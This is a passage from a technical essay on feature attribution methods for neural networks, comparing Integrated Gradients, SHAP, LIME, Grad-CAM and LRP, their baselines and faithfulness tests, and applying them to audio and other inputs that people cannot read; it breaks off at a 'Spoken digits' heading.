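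The method depends on the path as well as the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that integrate along one path, only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. But most points on the line resemble neither the baseline nor real data, and the network's gradients there may be more or less arbitrary. For example, the midpoint between a zero vector and a word's embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word. The midpoint between silence and a spoken word is harmless, because it is the same word spoken more quietly.

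### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus's method of covering parts of a photograph needs no slopes. For single inputs and a zero baseline, it gives the leave-one-out score:

Oᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0)

Removing x₁ from the small network lowers the output from 5 to 2, and removing x₂ leaves it at 5. The score of 3 for x₁ is lower than the slope suggests because, as x₁ falls from 1 to 0, the second hidden unit switches off at 0.5, after which the output falls more slowly.

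Occlusion fails when inputs can substitute for each other. If a model returns the maximum of two sensor readings and the readings are equal, deleting either one leaves the output unchanged, so both get a score of zero. Covering larger patches helps, but the result then depends on the patch size. In a photograph that Ancona and colleagues tested, the scores concentrated on the main subject only when the patches were large. Occlusion is also slow, since every patch needs its own forward pass.

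In a related experiment, they deleted pixels from a handwritten zero one at a time, in the order each method ranked them, and measured the score for "zero". The pixels occlusion ranked highest affected the score more at first, but after about 20 deletions the set chosen by Integrated Gradients had the larger effect. White pixels in the middle of a zero matter little individually but a lot together.

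In the small network, no set of scores can be right for every deletion. Removing x₁ lowers the output by 3, removing x₂ doesn't change it, and removing both lowers it by 5. Scores of 3 and 0 match the single deletions but don't add up to 5. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compare, which include gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, predict the effects of deletions of every size only if the model behaves linearly. One very shallow classifier of film reviews behaved almost linearly, and all the methods agreed on it.

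### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the earnings of a team among its members. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are present, and d the number of inputs. Then

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over all sets without i. The second bracket is what input i adds to the set, and the first is the chance that exactly this set arrives before i in a random order.

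With two inputs there are only two orders. If x₁ is added first, the output rises from 0 to 5 and x₂ then adds nothing, which gives (5, 0). If x₂ is added first, it raises the output to 2 and x₁ adds the remaining 3, which gives (3, 2). The average is (4, 1). The score of 1 for x₂ comes from the case where x₂ is present and x₁ is absent, which never occurs on the straight line from zero. In that case the second hidden unit is already at zero and x₂ cannot push it lower, so only the positive effect of x₂ through the first unit remains.

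Sundararajan and colleagues compare Integrated Gradients with Shapley values on the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline to (1, 3). Shapley values attribute half to each input. The researchers concede that preferring one result is somewhat subjective.

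*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, a family of procedures for estimating these values, and presented it as a common measure that several earlier methods approximate. Exact values need one evaluation for each possible set of inputs, which is too many to compute with more than about 20 inputs, so they have to be estimated. A strong argument for the method is the theorem that only one formula satisfies a short list of reasonable requirements. But the theorem takes v(S) as given, and a network has no built-in way to treat an input as absent. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that researchers who define absence differently get different Shapley values for the same prediction.

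Suppose half of the data for the small network are (0, 0) and half are (1, 2), so that the average output is 2.5. We can replace an absent input with a value drawn from the data without regard to the other input. The Shapley values at (1, 2) are then 2 and 0.5. Alternatively, we can draw only values that occur together with the inputs that are present. Since x₁ is 1 whenever x₂ is 2, and vice versa, either input alone fixes the output at 5, and the Shapley values become 1.25 and 1.25. The first method shows more about the network but requires evaluating it at (1, 0) and (0, 2), which never occur. The second stays within the data but would give credit even to an input the network does not use, if that input is correlated with one it does use. The choice matters a great deal for sound waves, because their neighbouring samples are strongly correlated.

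### LIME and Grad-CAM

LIME switches parts of the input on and off at random and fits a simple formula to the model's answers. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, write it as the search for the formula g that minimises

Σ_z π(z) · (f(x_z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here z lists which parts of the input are kept, x_z is the input with the other parts removed, π(z) gives more weight to versions close to the original, and Ω penalises complicated formulas. The scores are the coefficients of g, which is usually a weighted sum with few terms.

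The small network has four on-off versions. If all four get equal weight and there is no penalty, LIME's coefficients are 4 and 1, the same as the Shapley values. If the weight halves with every missing input, they are 3.67 and 0.67. If the version with both inputs missing gets zero weight, they are 3 and 0, the same as under occlusion. The user's definition of "close" therefore shifts the result between Shapley values and occlusion scores. With one particular set of weights, the regression gives Shapley values for any number of inputs, and KernelSHAP, SHAP's general-purpose estimator, uses those weights. For larger inputs, LIME samples only some of the versions, so two runs can give different scores.

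Grad-CAM was made for convolutional networks and has no counterpart in the two-input example. The last convolutional layer of such a network holds a stack of feature maps, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image. With Aᵏ for the k-th map and y_c for the class score, the heatmap is

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ), where αₖ is the average of ∂y_c/∂Aᵏ over all positions

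The software then enlarges this coarse picture to the size of the photograph. Grad-CAM shows roughly which regions supported the class. It does not score individual pixels, and it cannot show evidence against the class because the ReLU removes it. Averaging the slopes can also hide a region's contribution. If a map has the values 3 and 1 at two positions and the slopes there are 1 and −1, the average slope is zero and the map disappears from the heatmap, although the first position raised the score by 3. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant, HiResCAM, that avoids this by multiplying values and slopes position by position. Both versions need an input in which neighbouring values belong together, as they do in a recording but usually not across the columns of a table.

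### Choosing a baseline for inputs that people cannot read

Almost all of these methods need a baseline value to represent absence. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for photographs and a zero embedding for text, and advise developers to check that the model's score at the baseline is close to zero. A black image seems natural for photographs because anyone can see that it shows nothing.

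Ancona and colleagues point out that a baseline has to be a possible input, so the method cannot distinguish a missing pixel from one that happens to have the baseline value. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, even if it belongs to a black cat that the network recognised. In their own digit images, pixel values ran from −1 for background to 1 for ink, so their zero baseline was a mid-grey that matched neither. Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image. They report work in which a zero and an average baseline gave most scores different signs.

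When people cannot read an input, they cannot tell by looking at the baseline whether it means "nothing". Zero volts at an electrode is an ordinary reading that a brain recording passes through many times a second. In a heart trace, a flat line at zero volts is what a monitor shows when the heart has stopped. In a table, zero may be impossible, as it is for blood pressure. A zero embedding belongs to no word, so the network's output for it is an extrapolation beyond the training data. Checking that the output is near zero helps only a little, because an input that contains information can also produce an output near zero.

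Substitutes borrowed from image work change what a heatmap measures, often without anyone noticing. When a photograph is blurred, it loses detail, but people can see what is left. Blurring a waveform removes its high frequencies, so a heatmap measured against the blurred version mainly shows what those frequencies contributed.

Averaging over many baselines drawn from real data is probably the safest choice for inputs that people cannot read. Nobody then has to decide what an empty input looks like, and the scores describe how a recording differs from typical ones. The scores also depend on whose recordings are in the collection, so comparing a patient with healthy volunteers will produce a different heatmap from comparing the same patient with others on the ward.

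### How much the methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. By disagreement they meant different top features, a different order or opposite signs. Nearly all thought the raw numbers were not comparable.

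Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over copies of the input with random noise added. On a neural network that predicted risk ratings of criminal defendants from seven features, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, but the two groups agreed poorly with each other. This is unsurprising, since the first group measures slopes and the second measures contributions.

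Agreement was worse on news sentences, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top eleven words. On photographs, the rank correlation (1 means identical order) was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP but 0.001, or almost none, between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

LIME and KernelSHAP, which are nearly the same method, scored whole regions outlined in advance, while the other two methods scored single pixels and measure different things. The comparison therefore doesn't quite show that scores for large meaningful patches are reliable and scores for pixels are not. The result is still discouraging for waveforms and spectra, which researchers often score sample by sample.

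Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations for the defendant model and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know what to do, even though the model's seven features had plain names, such as age and number of previous offences. Participants chose KernelSHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it.

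*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets engineers control how much the methods disagree by adjusting a setting when they train the model. This changes the model instead of the methods. It could be useful if the resulting model is simpler and therefore easier to describe, but agreement alone is weak evidence that the scores are right, because two methods can agree on the wrong features.

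### Stating the choices

Sarpong and Commey trace most of these problems to five choices that papers leave unstated: how the method represents absent inputs, which baseline it uses, which path it follows, which altered inputs it samples, and which quantity it conserves while passing scores back through the network. For example, saturation comes from measuring the slope at a single point, unstable LIME scores come from the sampling, and implausible SHAP scores can come from combinations of inputs that never occur.

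On this view, a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if both rest on the same choices. Before calling them inconsistent, a researcher should check that they explain the same output at the same level of detail, compare their baselines and how they treat absent features, and rule out sampling error. By this standard, much of the disagreement Krishna and colleagues measured arises because the methods compute different quantities. That is a fair objection to treating the disagreement as a defect of the methods, but it does not help a practitioner who has two conflicting heatmaps and does not know which quantity they need.

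Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for papers that report attributions:

- on the question: the model and the output explained, what counts as one part of the input and how the scores became colours, and the baseline;
- on the method: the treatment of absent inputs, the path or sampling scheme, the mathematical properties that hold, and the size of the approximation error;
- on the evidence: a test that the scores depend on what the model learned, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known failures that could apply.

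For a coloured waveform, this would mean stating that each part is one sample, whether the baseline was silence or other recordings, and whether anyone smoothed the colours. Another researcher could then repeat the calculation and explain a different result. The checklist is a proposal in a preprint, and its usefulness has not yet been tested. A stated baseline may still be a poor choice. None of the ten items covers whether readers can make sense of the parts, so a paper on brain recordings could complete the list and still print a heatmap that its readers cannot interpret.

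## Whether the scores reflect what the model learned

There is no known correct heatmap to compare a heatmap with, and the outline of the object is a poor substitute. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a handwritten 3. A heatmap that colours the whole digit doesn't explain why the network answered "3" and not "8" or "9", even though it looks sensible. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by altering the input and measuring how the output changes, or by altering the model and checking how the heatmap responds.

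### Deleting the highest-scored parts

If the scores are right, destroying the highest-scored parts should lower the output fastest. Samek and colleagues rank the regions of an image by relevance, overwrite the first with random values, run the network, overwrite the second as well, and continue for L steps. Their measure is the average fall in the output:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]⟩

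Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k deletions, k runs from 0 to L, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images.

The small network with y = 5 at (1, 2) shows how this works, using zeros instead of random values. Replacing x₁ first gives outputs of 5, 2 and 0, so the falls from 5 are 0, 3 and 5, and their average is 2.67. Replacing x₂ first gives outputs of 5, 5 and 0, and the average fall is 1.67. A heatmap that ranks x₁ first therefore does better on the test. But the test uses only the ranking, so the basic, epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules, which all rank x₁ first, would tie even though their scores differ.

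Samek and colleagues ran the test on 5,040 photographs from each of three collections. They overwrote the 100 highest-ranked squares of 9 by 9 pixels, or 15.7 per cent of each image, and repeated this ten times. LRP produced the largest fall on all three collections. Second was deconvolution, Zeiler and Fergus's method of running a network backwards while discarding negative signals. Gradient maps came last, and on one collection they did worse than overwriting squares in random order. Several of the researchers had developed LRP, but the team used networks that other people had trained and did not tune LRP's settings for the test.

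The main weakness is that a photograph with a hundred squares of coloured noise resembles nothing in the training data. The output may fall because the squares remove evidence the network was using or because the image is so unfamiliar. Replacing each square with a blurred copy of itself alters the image less, but Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) concede in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that different replacements give different results.

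Hooker and colleagues avoid the problem by deleting the top-ranked pixels and training a new network on the altered images. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf report in *When Explanations Lie* (2020) that Integrated Gradients did worse than a random ranking in that experiment. But the new network may use evidence that the original did not, so retraining reveals more about the data than about the original network.

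### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) kept the input the same and replaced the network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output down. They compared each new heatmap with the original. Whatever a network has learned is in its weights, so a heatmap that stays the same cannot be showing what the network learned.

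A second test compared the heatmaps of a properly trained network with those of a network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same heatmaps as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the heatmaps could not reflect the link between scan and diagnosis.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed when layers were randomised, as they should. Guided Backpropagation heatmaps hardly changed, however many layers were randomised. This method computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU in the backward pass. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in the code had exaggerated this result, but in their own test the heatmap still did not change when they randomised the last layer.

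With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, a bird in a photograph remained visible in the heatmap after several blocks of layers had become random. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once, and the rank correlation with the original scores fell to about zero. The bird remained visible because both methods multiply gradients by the input, and an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image, especially if it has a background of zeros. Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP, but the same reasoning applies to its basic rule, which equals gradient times input in ReLU networks without biases.

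They also compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a model. Some heatmaps looked very similar to that output. Someone who sees a bird's outline in a heatmap therefore cannot conclude that the network used the outline.

Weight randomisation is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, applies it to a new kind of image classifier. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that methods that fail this test can do very well on other measures.

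The test also has a serious weakness, because it favours methods that draw noisy heatmaps. Researchers often compare heatmaps with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures and includes the covariance of the two pictures as a factor. If both heatmaps are random dots, their covariance is about zero, and so is their similarity. A method that ignored the model and drew random dots would therefore get a nearly perfect result. Binder and colleagues prove that uncorrelated heatmaps minimise the expected index under mild conditions. They argue that gradient methods do well in the test partly because the gradients of deep ReLU networks look like noise. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may make gradients even noisier, in which case some of the change in a heatmap would come from added noise.

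### Rules that lose the later layers

Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that the alpha-beta rule gave the same heatmap for the dog and the cat in one photograph. Sixt and colleagues explain why this happens when α = 1 and β = 0. Each unit passes its relevance down in shares that are never negative, so its heatmap is a weighted average of the heatmaps for the units below it. Repeating this averaging through the layers makes the heatmaps more and more alike.

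In the small network, h₁ passes a third of its relevance to x₁, and h₂ passes all of its relevance to x₁. Whatever the output layer does, x₁'s share is between 33 and 100 per cent. Suppose we add layers of two units each, in which the first unit passes 60 per cent of its relevance to the first unit below and 40 per cent to the second, while the second unit passes 30 and 70 per cent. After one added layer, x₁'s share is between 60 and 80 per cent. After two it is between 68 and 74, and after three between 70.4 and 72.2, so changing the output layer barely changes the heatmap.

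Each layer's shares form a non-negative matrix. By the general theorem, a long product of such matrices converges to a matrix of rank one if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. A rank-one matrix turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. Later layers can then change the strength of the whole heatmap but not its pattern, and that difference disappears when the software scales the colours.

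Sixt and colleagues tested rules that the proof does not cover. They started the backward pass from two random sets of relevance scores and measured how similar the sets had become in the lower layers. They used 200 images and three networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a deeper network with shortcuts between its layers.

| Rule or method | Influence of later layers on the pattern | Basis |
|---|---|---|
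| Alpha 1, beta 0 | Fades | Proof and measurement |
| Deep Taylor decomposition with that rule | Fades | Proof and measurement |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | Fades | Measurement |
| Basic rule near the output, alpha-beta below | Coarse changes only on VGG-16, fades on ResNet-50 | Measurement |
| Basic rule | Remains | Measurement; equals gradient times input |
| DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference input | Remains | Measurement |
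| Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, occlusion, SHAP | Remains | These use true gradients or only the model's outputs |

The difference arises because relevance can be negative. Under the basic rule, h₂ passes on 4 and −2, so x₁ receives 200 per cent of h₂'s relevance, and a mixture of shares can fall outside the range of the shares it combines. Larger values of α and β, such as 5 and 4, also slowed convergence on VGG-16 but made the heatmaps noisy.

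The findings matter because LRP's developers suggest α = 1 and β = 0 for an unfamiliar ReLU network. With this setting, Sixt and colleagues produced practically identical heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from the same photograph. The combination of rules that Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommend helped only partly. On VGG-16, the layers near the output could brighten or darken whole areas of the heatmap but not pick out different details within them.

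Not every use of relevance heatmaps has this problem. In brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, local low-level features may be enough to find the evidence, and a scan does not usually contain a second object that supports a different answer.

### The reply from LRP's developers

Binder and colleagues, several of whom had developed LRP, began by showing that the two standard tests gave conflicting results. LRP variants and Guided Backpropagation did badly when the researchers randomised the model's weights. But the same methods clearly beat gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients when the researchers replaced the 30 highest-scored patches in each of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies.

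Their explanation is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact, so a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, whether their weights are trained or random. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. In their experiment, randomising one layer of such a network left the scores of its 1,000 classes clearly correlated with the old scores and barely changed the LRP heatmap.

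Strongly active units also tend to dominate under random weights. If two groups have the same number of units, and every unit in one is at least ten times as active as any in the other, the weaker group has at most about a 3 per cent chance of contributing more to a positive sum, according to their theorem. The regions that strongly activate the lower layers therefore keep most of the relevance after the upper layers are randomised.

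Binder and colleagues accept weight randomisation as a yes-or-no test of whether a heatmap depends on the weights, but they object to ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change. Their objection is a good reason not to prefer a method merely because its heatmaps change the most.

This objection does not refute the convergence theorem, which concerns a product of matrices and does not require random weights. It also does not explain the heatmaps for the Persian cat and the spaniel, which came from a fully trained network with only the class changed. In a larger comparison of that kind, the structural similarity between heatmaps for the correct class and a random class was close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Shared lower layers can explain some resemblance, but they are unlikely to explain nearly identical heatmaps. Using α = 1 and β = 0 throughout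 the network is therefore a poor choice for finding out why a network chose one class over another.

### Suppressors

A heatmap can be faithful and still mislead. Suppose one sensor records a signal s together with noise d, and a second sensor records only the noise. The label is s. The inputs are then x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, and the model

f(x) = x₁ − x₂

recovers the label perfectly. For s = 1 and d = 3 the inputs are (4, 3), the output is 1, and LRP gives the scores (4, −3). Because the model is linear, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and occlusion with a zero baseline all give the same scores. Yet the second sensor contains no information about s. It is a suppressor, an input that says nothing about the label by itself but helps the model to remove noise from another input.

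The score of −3 is correct as a description of the model, which subtracts the second reading. An engineer who maintains the system needs to know that if that sensor broke and read zero, the output would jump from 1 to 4.

The score is misleading as a description of the world. A biologist who used the heatmap to look for signs of a disease would look at the second sensor and find only noise. The colours can also reverse while the label stays the same. With s = 1 and d = −2, the inputs are (−1, −2), the output is still 1, and the scores are (−1, 2). The sensor that carries the signal now appears as evidence against the answer, and the noise sensor appears as evidence for it. In general, the scores are s + d and −d, so when the noise is strong, the heatmap shows almost only noise.

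In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) hold attribution methods to a stricter standard: a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. By this standard the −3 is an error, but deletion tests score it well because deleting the second reading changes the output a great deal. The standard is useful for learning about disease or finding a confounder in the training data, but the engineer who relied on it would miss that the system depends on the second sensor.

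Testing each input separately for association with the label can distinguish the two cases. If the model relies on an input that has no association with the label, that input may be a suppressor. The test works even when nobody can read the input. It can fail when two inputs predict the label only in combination, because each looks uninformative alone.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

The best-known success of LRP is the discovery of a copyright watermark that an image classifier used to recognise horses. Clark and colleagues asked whether the watermark had lit up because the classifier relied on it or simply because it was conspicuous. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection:

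- in the confounded version, a translucent watermark covered part of 80 per cent of the dog images and 20 per cent of the cat images;
- in the balanced version, it appeared on half of the images of each animal;
- in the third version, there was no watermark.

They trained networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points for each split. The networks learned different things from the two versions. Accuracy here is the chance that a network rates a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat, so guessing scores 0.5. Networks trained on the confounded version scored 0.92 on images like those in their training data, but 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal. Networks trained on the balanced version scored about 0.89 on both kinds of images.

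Each network then classified the same test images with and without the watermark. For every heatmap, Clark and colleagues divided the average absolute score inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. If scores reflect what a network has learned, this ratio should be much higher for the confounded networks than for the balanced ones. But it was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it in all three settings. For LRP with the epsilon rule on cat images, the average ratio was 1.97 for confounded networks, 1.76 for balanced ones and 2.32 for networks trained without watermarks. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, had a ratio of 1.79.

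The next table gives the percentage of the variation in this ratio that each factor explained. The first column of figures covers all three settings, and the second compares the confounded with the balanced networks. Gradient SHAP is a version of SHAP that uses gradients.

| Method | Watermark present or absent | Watermark predicted the class or not |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 64 | 2 |
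| Gradient SHAP | 63 | 2 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 67 | 3 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 54 | 3 |

With all three settings included, training explained between 8 and 31 per cent, mainly because the watermark stood out most for networks trained without watermarks.

A second experiment, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, varied the brightness of whole images. In the confounded version, half of the animals were darker than normal and half of the vehicles were brighter. Every method except deconvolution assigned more relevance to the brightness values in brighter test images and less in darker ones, whether or not brightness had predicted the class in training.

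Clark and colleagues also repeated the watermark experiment with inverted colour coding, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white. The pictures looked exactly as before, and the networks classified them equally well. But Gradient SHAP and LRP with the epsilon rule now gave the watermarked area less relevance when the watermark was present than when it was absent, and Integrated Gradients did the same in the confounded and balanced settings. Deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule still gave the area more relevance when the watermark was present. The first three methods multiply by the input value or by its distance from zero, so a bright watermark loses relevance when bright pixels have small numbers. Inverting the coding also turned the zero baseline from black to white, which changes what the scores measure and could be used to defend the methods, but few people who look at a heatmap would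 expect it to depend on how the file stores white.

The study is strong evidence that a watermark highlighted in a heatmap does not prove that the network relied on it. It is weaker evidence for the broader conclusion that attributions are largely independent of the model. The figure of 3 per cent, for example, comes from pooling images with and without the watermark, and the presence of the watermark accounts for most of the variation. The published means and standard errors imply that, among watermarked images alone, training explained roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the variation for every method except deconvolution, whose results differed between cats and dogs. This effect is still modest, and nobody could detect it from one heatmap.

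Taking absolute values also makes two different cases look alike. A confounded network should treat the watermark as evidence for "dog" nearly every time, while a balanced network might treat it as evidence for "dog" in some places and against it in others. In the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues, it was the sign that changed when the weights were randomized. Many published heatmaps also show absolute values, though, so their readers face the same problem.

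High scores on an irrelevant watermark may also be faithful. The accuracy of networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 on the balanced test set, where watermarks appeared, so the watermark did affect their outputs. A balanced network may have learned to subtract it, as in the suppressor example. To test whether the scores are faithful or only reflect how conspicuous the watermark is, one could remove it from each image and compare the change in the network's output with the watermark's score.

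The networks were small, with three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and all methods ran with default settings. Clark and colleagues defend the defaults by arguing that users can tune a method towards the right answer only if they already know it. They leave to later work whether other kinds of network behave differently. They also did not control for the cats and dogs in the images, which may have received as much relevance as the watermark or more.

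### What the impossibility theorems prove

Experiments of this kind don't show whether a better method would solve the problem. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit for methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output. If two models are added together, a linear method's scores for the combined model are the sum of its scores for each. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties, which textbooks usually count as strengths.

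A model with one input shows how completeness alone can hide what matters. Compare

f(x) = x and g(x) = 4 ReLU(x) − 6 ReLU(x − 0.5)

The models f and g are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0, any complete method must therefore give x a score of 1 in both models. But g rises to 2 at x = 0.5 and then falls, so at x = 1 a small increase in x raises f and lowers g. Nobody can use the score to predict which will happen. If the method is also linear, a similar argument applies to models with many inputs.

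According to the theorems, a person who relies on scores from such methods may do no better than random guessing at questions about how the model behaves near the input. These include whether the output would rise if a feature increased, whether the model depends on a spurious feature, and what someone refused a loan should change to get a different answer. The proof assumes that the possible models include sufficiently flexible functions, a condition that neural networks easily meet, and that the person knows nothing else that would rule out any of those models.

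This worst-case result shows that misleading models exist, not that training usually produces them. A network that behaves almost linearly around the input would cause little trouble. The theorems also don't cover the plain gradient, which is not complete and would immediately distinguish f from g, or the alpha-beta rule, which is not linear. But a method outside the theorems can still be untrustworthy, as the convergence of the alpha-beta rule shows.

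Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely, then running the model on altered inputs to answer it. For the two functions above, this means raising x slightly and checking the output. The advice is sound wherever people can say which change they care about. Someone can ask what would happen if a loan applicant earned more, but it is hard to think of a reason to ask about a slight increase in sample 4,117 of a recording.

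### Why such errors are harder to notice in unreadable inputs

People found several of these errors by looking at heatmaps of photographs. Identical heatmaps for the dog and the cat were suspicious because the two animals were in different places. In a recording, the evidence for a male voice and for a female voice may well lie in the same stretch of sound, so if a converging rule produced the same heatmap for both, people would have no reason to suspect an error.

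Anyone can see that the letters in a watermark have nothing to do with dogs. A similarly irrelevant feature in a waveform might be a click or a loud passage. Methods that multiply by the input tend to colour large values, so they would mark the loud passage under almost any model, and the mark would look like a discovery to someone who cannot read the waveform. A suppressor is just as hard to recognise, since a channel of electrical noise among sixty unlabelled channels looks much like the rest.

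Sixt and colleagues add that people easily blame the network for a strange heatmap, because no one knows the true explanation. When people cannot read the input, the heatmap does not even look strange to them. They can still compare it with the raw signal and the output of a simple filter, randomise the network's weights, shuffle the labels, and test each channel on its own against the label. If a heatmap closely follows the loudness of a recording and stays the same after the weights are randomised, it reflects the recording rather than the network.

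## Heatmaps on sound, heart traces and spectra

People may be unable to read a heatmap of a recording even if it has passed every check and its scores are correct, because each score belongs to a single moment and the model relied on a property that no single moment has. A calculation with eight numbers can show this.

### A tone in eight samples

Take one full cycle of a pure tone, measured at eight equally spaced moments:

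xₙ = cos(πn/4), for n = 0 to 7

The samples are 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0 and 0.71. The simplest detector for this tone is a linear model whose weights are the same eight numbers. It multiplies each sample by its weight and adds up the products, which gives an output of 4. Since the model is linear, the relevance of a sample is simply its product:

(1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5)

These scores add up to 4, and there is nothing wrong with them. The heatmap would show two strong spots and two blank ones, and a viewer might conclude that something important happens at samples 0 and 4 and nothing at samples 2 and 6.

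Now shift the signal and the detector by two samples, a quarter of a cycle. The output is 4 again, but the relevance is

(0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5)

The strong spots are now where the blank ones were, although the tone's pitch and loudness have not changed. The detector responds to a frequency of one cycle per eight samples, and a single sample has no frequency. A network that recognises the tone wherever it starts would need several such detectors, and the spots would move along with the wave.

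The discrete Fourier transform describes the same eight samples as a sum of waves at eight frequencies, numbered from 0 to 7 by how many cycles fit into the recording. For ordinary signals, frequencies 5, 6 and 7 mirror 3, 2 and 1 and add no information. Frequency 1 and its mirror, frequency 7, each receive a relevance of 2, and the others receive zero. The shifted version gives the same result. If the recorder takes 8,000 samples a second, frequency 1 is 1,000 hertz (cycles per second), which a reader can look up or play on a loudspeaker.

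Both heatmaps correctly divide the same 4 points of output. They differ only in their units, which determine whether anyone can read the result.

### A layer that changes the units

*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) turns this change of units into a method for trained networks. The method places two layers in front of the network, which together form a virtual inspection layer. The first converts the samples into frequencies, and the second converts the frequencies back into the original samples. The network receives the same input as before, so its output is unchanged and it needs no retraining. In the backward pass, LRP runs down to the samples as usual, then takes one more step through the second added layer and stops at the frequencies.

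The extra step is LRP's basic rule again, applied to the frequencies that add up to each sample. Write r_k for the strength of frequency k, φ_k for its phase (where in its cycle the wave starts) and N for the number of samples. Then

R_k = (r_k / √N) · Σₙ cos(2πkn/N − φ_k) · Rₙ/xₙ

In the example, r₁ is √2, N is 8, the phase is zero, and each ratio Rₙ/xₙ is the detector's weight. The sum is 4, so R₁ = (√2/√8) × 4 = 2, as above. The formula uses only the samples and their scores, so it adds almost no computation. The total relevance stays the same. Other attribution methods can use the same two layers, and any invertible linear transformation can replace the Fourier transform.

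Frequencies for a whole recording don't show when anything happened, which matters for speech. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore also cut the recording into short windows and transform each separately, which gives relevance over both time and frequency. But short windows can miss a frequency, as the eight samples show. If they are split into two windows of four, each window holds only half a cycle of the tone. The waves that fit into such a window make 0, 1 or 2 cycles in it, or 0, 2 or 4 cycles in the full eight samples, so the true frequency is missing. Of the 4 points of relevance, 3 now fall on a tone of twice the true frequency, and the remaining point is split between the constant part and the highest frequency.

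Vielhaben and colleagues measured how much this matters in a test with a known answer. They generated signals of 2,560 samples by adding up sine waves and noise, and trained a small network to recognise which of four particular frequencies were present. Since the network was right more than 99 per cent of the time, they assumed it relied on those frequencies. They then measured what share of the positive relevance fell on the right frequencies in 1,000 test signals.

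| Map | Little noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency only | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Time and frequency, windows of half the signal | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Time and frequency, windows of a quarter | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Time and frequency, windows of a tenth | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The drop from 0.94 to 0.80 comes from small amounts of relevance on high frequencies that contained only noise. When the researchers left those frequencies out of the count, the gap disappeared. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did exactly as well as LRP, because a network with two hidden layers is almost linear on this task. The plain gradient scored 0.51 with little noise and 0.46 with heavy noise. In the time map of the same signals, relevance was spread almost evenly, and nobody could have identified the four frequencies from it.

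The test favors the method because the researchers built the task from frequencies and then looked for the answer in frequencies. It does show that the extra step works as intended when the task depends on frequency.

### Spoken digits

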